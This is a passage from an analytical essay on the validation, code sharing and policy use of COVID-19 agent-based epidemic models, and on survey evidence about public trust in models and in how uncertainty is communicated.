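The 35% for validation is probably too high as well. Von Hoene and colleagues counted comparisons with observed data and with other models as validation, even if the modellers had used the same data for calibration. Kerkmann and colleagues used the same data for both in their model of the German city of Brunswick. They tried 7,776 combinations of five unknown values, with 11 runs for each, and looked for the best match to deaths, intensive-care patients and positive tests over all 90 days they studied. They call this "fitting and validation", but a close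 match to those 90 days is calibration in the sense used here. They also set several other values by hand, including the effect of masks.

The figure for open-source software understates its use. It covers platforms built for agent-based modelling, such as NetLogo, but not code that a team wrote in a general-purpose programming language and published. Covasim, written in Python, was among the models that other researchers reused most often, appearing in 30 of the studies.

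Von Hoene and colleagues found that 41% of the agent-based studies they reviewed shared their code. They compare this with *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* (Zavalis and Ioannidis, 2022), which found that 25% of infectious disease models of all types published in 2021 came with code. Among the agent-based studies from that year, the share was 46%. The samples differ, but agent-based modellers do not seem less likely than other modellers to share code. Still, outsiders could not check the 59% of studies without shared code the way the Edinburgh team checked CovidSim, where the released files exposed a mistake in one of the scenarios.

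Only nine studies, under 2%, aimed to forecast the epidemic. More than half tested policies or health behaviour, such as mask rules and school closures. Criticism of failed forecasts therefore applies to very few of these papers. However, scenarios are harder to check against events than forecasts, which may be one reason so few teams reported any validation.

### Studies that claimed to be useful for policy

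A study counted as claiming policy use if it contained even one sentence suggesting that the model could, for instance, "inform" or "guide" decisions. Far fewer studies (73) reported working with stakeholders, a group that included health ministries but also university administrations and religious leaders. In 16 of the 536 studies, stakeholders used the results to make decisions.

Studies that claimed policy use were more likely to report validation than those that did not (41% against 24%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. Even so, 209 of the 354 studies that claimed policy use described no validation, and 293 reported no contact with anyone who might use the model.

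Studies that claimed to be useful for policy also shared their code less often than those that did not, 39% against 45%. A six-point gap between groups of this size would arise by chance about one time in six, so it is safer to conclude only that the claim did not make authors more likely to share their code.

### Changes between 2020 and 2023

The share of studies that reported validation rose from 22% in 2020 to 43% in 2023, and the share that involved stakeholders rose from 5% to 17%. The 2020 figures come from only 58 studies, so 5% is three papers. Part of the improvement is probably because modellers had three years of data to compare their results with by 2023.

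Sharing code requires no data, and the proportion of studies that did so hardly changed over the four years. Von Hoene and colleagues suggest time pressure, cost and lack of awareness among the reasons for this and for poor documentation. They add that several journals recommend sharing code and documenting models, but that journals do not usually require either. Time pressure alone is not a convincing explanation, since teams that published in 2023 had far more time than those that published in 2020. Code sharing would probably rise quickly if journals refused to publish simulations without it.

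Publications peaked between July and September 2021, more than a year after the first lockdowns. Mhade and colleagues also found a peak in 2021. The earliest study in Von Hoene's sample dates from 20 May 2020, and more than half appeared in 2022 or 2023, after most of the decisions about closures and first vaccinations. Publication dates exaggerate the delay, because some teams, such as the Berlin group, briefed officials long before a journal published their work. But a team without such contacts could hardly have influenced those decisions through a journal article.

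### What the review cannot show

Von Hoene and colleagues recorded what authors reported, so a team that tested its program every day but did not mention it counts as not having verified it. Only 13% of studies mentioned verification, although most programmers test their code in some way.

The review also leaves out most of the documents that governments received, including Report 9, the MODUS-COVID reports and the Doherty report of 2021, because they were not journal articles or conference papers. The percentages therefore describe academic publications about COVID-19 and cannot show whether the advice to ministers was better or worse documented.

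The review did not test whether any model was correct, so a high score is not evidence of a correct result. A study can meet all nine criteria and still start from an R that is too low, as Report 9 did. The criteria are worth applying, though, because they make such errors easier for others to find.

### Publishing work done for governments

Larsen and Kraay argued in 2024 for closing the gap between government reports and published studies. They praised Conway and colleagues for publishing the modelling behind Australia's vaccination target, because readers can then see which questions the government asked and why it chose as it did. They also praised the team for rerunning the model with later data on Delta. They argued that showing how new information changes a result may help keep the public's trust, which fell when official advice on masks and how the virus spreads kept changing.

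When a model's results do not clearly favour one option, Larsen and Kraay want authors to explain how the government chose, even if its reasons had nothing to do with the model. That is good advice, but modellers can follow it only if ministers tell them the reasons, and British modellers often complained that nobody told them.

Larsen and Kraay also warn against applying one country's results to another. Australia was a rich island with few infections. Many poorer countries may have been unable to reach 60% to 70% vaccine coverage, and their governments could not sustain long lockdowns because people lost the income they needed for food. But the United States, Britain and China account for 39% of the studies in Von Hoene's sample, and Mhade and colleagues found that richer countries were the subject of more studies, so a health ministry in a poor country would often have had to use results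 from a rich one or commission its own study.

### Two recent models

The newer models show the same mixture of good and poor practice. *GEPOC ABM* (Bicher, Brunmeir and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a country's whole population. The model comes from the company dwh and TU Wien, two of the institutions behind the Austrian vaccination model, and researchers have also used it to simulate COVID-19. The description follows ODD closely, so a reader can quickly see what the model does. Each agent has a date of birth and a sex. On every birthday, the computer draws random numbers to decide whether the agent will die, emigrate or have a child in the coming year. The paper even notes that agents cannot have twins, so users must adjust the birth rate to compensate.

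Bicher and colleagues deliberately leave out the program and the data processing, which they say may be at least as difficult as designing the model. Their document therefore meets the standard for description very well, but readers cannot use it to judge how accurate a particular simulation is.

*ABM-SIRTEM* (Paul, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines a compartmental model of infection with agents who decide how far to comply with restrictions. The agents gain money and well-being from meeting people but lose by risking infection, and they copy others with the same type of job and state of health who are doing better. The team calibrated the model on test results from Arizona, Florida, Minnesota and Wisconsin.

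Paul and colleagues acknowledge that many inputs have no known true value, and that a good fit to the calibration data does not show that the model can forecast or that its compliance curves are real. They held back no data to test the model. The fit is also weak evidence because they estimated a new transmission value for every week, and these values can compensate for almost any error elsewhere in the model.

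The paper appears to contain an error in its formula for the infection rate. It defines compliance as a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a person avoids all voluntary contacts, and calculates the infection rate by multiplying the weekly transmission value by average compliance. As printed, the formula makes infection rise with compliance, so an increase in compliance from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the infection rate by a fifth. The weekly transmission values could fall to compensate, in which case the simulated test results would still look reasonable.

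Readers can find this problem because the paper prints its formulas. To tell whether it is a misprint or a mistake in the model, they need the program, which the team plans to release only on publication. This wait is unnecessary. Other modellers had already made their code public when their paper, *Generalized Machine Learning for Fast Calibration of Agent-Based Epidemic Models* (2025), appeared. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention funded that study.

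## What surveys show about public trust in the models

Published code helps experts check a model, but most people who lived under the restrictions heard about models on the news. They did not know the scientists and could not check the results, but had to judge them when ministers cited them to justify decisions. People can trust a model, its authors and the government to different degrees. Someone might think that Report 9 was sound and Ferguson honest, yet believe that ministers quoted him only when it suited them.

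### The British survey of 2021

McCabe and Donnelly (2023), in *Public awareness of and opinions on the use of mathematical transmission modelling*, surveyed two groups of adults in the United Kingdom in the summer of 2021. The research platform Prolific picked the first group, about 500 people, from its pool of volunteers to match the population in characteristics such as age, sex, country of birth and employment. They answered between 7 and 9 July, and 504 of them gave complete personal details. The second group was 202 people who followed a link posted on Twitter by the researchers, their collaborators and accounts linked to their departments.

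McCabe and Donnelly defined a transmission model as a mathematical model that simulates quantities such as daily deaths or infections, which includes both CovidSim and simple compartmental models. The American and later studies do not single out agent-based models either, so none of these studies can show whether people trust them more or less than other kinds.

| Question | Online panel (504) | Twitter (202) |
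|---|---|---|
| Knew before the pandemic that models informed health policy | 27% | 57% |
| Knew this during the pandemic | 74% | 97% |
| Average reliability score, before the pandemic (1 to 10) | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Average reliability score, during the pandemic | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| High trust in government health advice, before / during | 26% / 17% | 32% / 9% |
| No trust in government health advice, before / during | 10% / 25% | 10% / 38% |
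| Government is responsible for informing the public about modelling | 92% | 91% |
| Model developers are responsible | 39% | 64% |

The 74% may be slightly too high, because the question gave lockdowns as an example of a policy that models had informed, which could have prompted some people to say yes.

The panel's average score of 6.9 for the use of models in policy is fairly favourable. About 44% of the panel gave a score of 8 or more, and 11% gave 4 or less. The rise from 6.3 is much weaker evidence, because respondents gave both scores in July 2021 and had to recall what they had thought before the pandemic. Many of the "before" scores must be guesses, since 62% of the panel said they had not known about transmission modelling then, yet all but four people rated its earlier reliability.

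Trust in government advice fell while the scores for models rose, so people did not simply extend their view of ministers to the models. McCabe and Donnelly write that trust in government advice "remained high", which is generous, since only 17% of the panel reported high trust and a quarter reported none. Their scale had no option between "moderate" and "none", so some of the 58% who chose "moderate" may also have lost much of their trust. Many respondents wrote that they trusted scientists and not politicians, but the survey did not ask about modellers separately, so it did not measure how common this view was.

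Almost all respondents named the government as responsible for informing the public, in a question that allowed several answers. About 46% of the panel said they knew too little about how the government had used modelling.

### What a self-selected sample does to the figures

Twitter users mostly saw the link because they followed someone interested in public health or modelling. About 36% of those who answered worked in education or research, compared with 17% of the panel. People who had never heard of epidemic models were unlikely to see the link and had little reason to click on it. If 74% of the population knows about the models and is eleven times as likely to answer as the rest, 97% of respondents will know about them.

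Recruiting through Twitter made the models look better known and the government look less trusted, but it hardly changed the average reliability score. Despite the similar averages, about 26% of the Twitter group rated models as less reliable during the pandemic than before, compared with 15% of the panel. A larger Twitter sample would not have corrected this bias, because it would have recruited more people of the same kind.

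The panel is better, but its members are also volunteers. Only 8% were over 65, although that age group makes up about a fifth of British adults. With 504 people, a figure such as 74% has a margin of sampling error of about four percentage points either way, not counting errors from who joins a panel. McCabe and Donnelly checked the panel against vaccination records and found it reasonably representative, since 87% had been vaccinated and the national rate was at least 77%, but this is a weak test of whether the panel's opinions about modelling are representative.

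### Trust in scientists who advise governments

In *‘Follow the science’* (2024), Seyd, Hamm and colleagues studied what makes people trust scientific advisers. In February 2022 they surveyed 1,501 people in Britain and 1,499 in the United States. Half of the respondents saw four pairs of imaginary scientists who were advising the government on COVID-19, and chose the one in each pair they would trust more for reliable information. The other half did the same with politicians. The descriptions differed in eight features, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

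The quality of a scientist's work mattered most. Respondents chose scientists with high-quality work 62% of the time and those with low-quality work 34%. They chose scientists who relied on the evidence alone 61% of the time and those who adjusted their decisions to politicians' views 40%. Publishing all data rather than none raised trust by 10 percentage points. Always admitting when the evidence did not support earlier claims, rather than rarely doing so, raised it by 12 percentage points.

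These results give modest support to expert commentaries' calls for modellers to be transparent. They also suggest a risk for modellers who work closely with ministers. Viewers of a press conference where scientists and ministers stand side by side may not see the difference between asking for the government's aims, as SPI-M-O's members did, and changing results to please politicians.

The experiment used invented scientists whose quality the researchers stated, but the same survey also asked about real scientists. People who strongly agreed that scientists had often wrongly predicted coronavirus infections rated their trust in scientists almost 1.9 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who strongly disagreed. They also trusted politicians less. Seyd and colleagues conclude that a government that relies on scientists may also lose trust when the scientists' predictions seem wrong.

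That is plausible, but distrust could also be the cause, because people who already distrust scientists are more likely to remember their predictions as wrong. Respondents may also have counted scenarios as predictions. If so, a modeller could lose trust over a scenario whose conditions never occurred.

Perceived rule-breaking showed a similar pattern. People who thought scientists never followed the coronavirus rules trusted scientists over 3.3 points less than people who thought they nearly always did, and they also trusted politicians less. But perceived rule-breaking by politicians had no significant link with trust in scientists. This is further evidence that people distinguish between the two groups, although their views of one are related to their views of the other.

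*Performing publics of science in the COVID-19 pandemic* reports on interviews in Austria, Bolivia, Germany, Italy, Mexico and Portugal. Among the interviewees, trust in official experts did not simply follow trust in the government. Those who distrusted scientists mentioned the scientists' political leanings, their eagerness to appear in the media, or companies' economic interests.

The largest recent survey, *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, covered 71,922 people. In most countries, most respondents trusted scientists and wanted them to be more involved in policymaking. This makes a general collapse of trust in scientists after the pandemic unlikely, but people can trust scientists and still doubt epidemic models.

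### Political attacks and alarming projections

Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, professors of government at Cornell University, tested how Americans react to what politicians and journalists say about COVID-19 models. They ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 adults in May and June 2020 and published the results in *Science Advances*. Medical News Today's *Difficulties in communicating COVID-19 science made clear in new study* describes the five:

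- The first compared criticism and support of the models by Republicans and by Democrats.
- The second used real statements by politicians who had criticised the models.
- The third presented reversals that followed new scientific findings, and framed them in different ways.
- The fourth and fifth compared messages that exaggerated the worst case, messages that used uncertainty to discredit the models, and more measured ones.

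Criticism of the models by Democrats lowered support for them, while criticism by Republicans had little effect, according to Cornell University's *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020). After respondents read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, disparaged the models, support for using them to guide reopening fell by 13%. Support for science in general also fell. The release does not make clear whether the 13% is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points.

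Kreps and Kriner attribute the difference between the effects of Democratic and Republican criticism to surprise. On their account, respondents expected Republicans to attack the models and discounted it, but saw no partisan motive when a Democrat did so. The first experiment counts against attributing the effect to Cuomo's unusual prominence that spring, because support also fell when respondents read that "some Democratic Governors" had questioned the models' accuracy (Dolan, 2020, *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust*). Among Democratic respondents, criticism by Republican governors raised support for the models.

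Alarming messages raised support for using models by 21%, mainly among people with less scientific knowledge. An article in *The Atlantic* used this style when it called Georgia's reopening an "experiment in human sacrifice". Reversals in scientific projections lowered trust in science. Kreps and Kriner warn that alarming messages may raise support at first but reduce it once the projections change. The warning is reasonable, but it combines the results of separate experiments.

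The experiments did not measure how long people's reactions to a short text lasted. Outside a survey, people hear competing claims for months, and one message may matter far less. Kriner told Dolan that he would like to know how people would respond three or four months later. The results also come from one country at a time when its parties were already divided over the pandemic, and party labels may influence people differently in Britain or Germany.

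In McCabe and Donnelly's British panel, 44% said they trusted government advice more when it changed because of new scientific evidence, 42% said it made no difference and 13% said they trusted it less. But the question gave that reason for the change, and people do not always predict their own reactions well.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

In American experiments, Kreps and Kriner found that people who read a projection of COVID-19 deaths as a range trusted scientists less than people who read a single number. However, Kreps said in Cornell's press release that leaders could acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence in science. Both can be true if the effect depends on how the message describes the uncertainty, as larger experiments have found.

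Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this with 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. (These are psychologists led from Cambridge, not the team behind Covasim.) All participants read that about 17% of infected people aged 70 to 80 need hospital care. One group also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and another read that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. Participants then rated the number and the people who had produced it on scales from 1 to 7:

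| Added to the message | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the people behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Sentence saying the figure is uncertain | −0.26 | −0.12 |

In one experiment, 2,309 people in Britain read real figures from Imperial College London in May 2020. Some saw the average number of daily deaths in the past week, and others saw a forecast of about 591 deaths a day for the following week, with or without its range of 371 to 1,081. Showing the range did not significantly change trust in the number or in the people who produced it. Adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered trust in the number from 4.12 to 3.76, but did not lower trust in the people who produced it.

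Kerr and colleagues conclude that communicators can safely give ranges. They have strong evidence that any immediate loss of trust is small. But in the British experiment, people who saw the range did not think the number was any more uncertain than people who saw the number alone did. Part of the reason the range did not reduce trust may be that readers took little notice of it. A ministry that prints a range may therefore keep the public's trust without conveying how uncertain the model is.

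More explicit warnings about uncertainty can lower trust. In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people who learned that the evidence behind a claim was of low or uncertain quality trusted the information less and used it less in their decisions. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports trials in Norway and the United States that tested information about wearing glasses to protect against COVID-19. Adding the margin of error to a plain-language summary lowered trust in the information in Norway. The reduction in the United States was smaller and could have been due to chance.

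Such a loss of trust is not necessarily bad, because people should rely less on a projection if most of its inputs are guesses, as they were in Report 9. A government that wants to inform people should accept the lower trust, even if it makes them harder to persuade.

Openness about uncertainty may also protect trust later, when estimates change. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, which either sounded certain or acknowledged uncertainty. Everyone then received conflicting information. Trust in the government and intention to get vaccinated fell more among those who had read the certain version. The difference in intention was about a third of a standard deviation (95% interval 0.12 to 0.56).

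This is good evidence for stating uncertainty from the start, though the sample was small and the subject was vaccines rather than epidemic models. It also suggests the Inquiry was unwise to omit the range when it summarised its estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths. Kerr and colleagues ask whether a range still protects trust if the true value falls outside it. That happened with the projection for Sweden, and none of these experiments tested such a case.

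Officials who use the models often want to see the uncertainty. *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers* surveyed 143 people from 46 countries who had taken part in policy discussions about COVID-19. In rich countries, 72% valued explicit statements of uncertainty, compared with 23% in the poorest countries, where few people answered the question. In interviews, participants said their confidence in a forecast depended on personal trust and working relationships as well as its statistical quality. The public has no such relationship with modellers and must rely largely on what ministers and journalists report.
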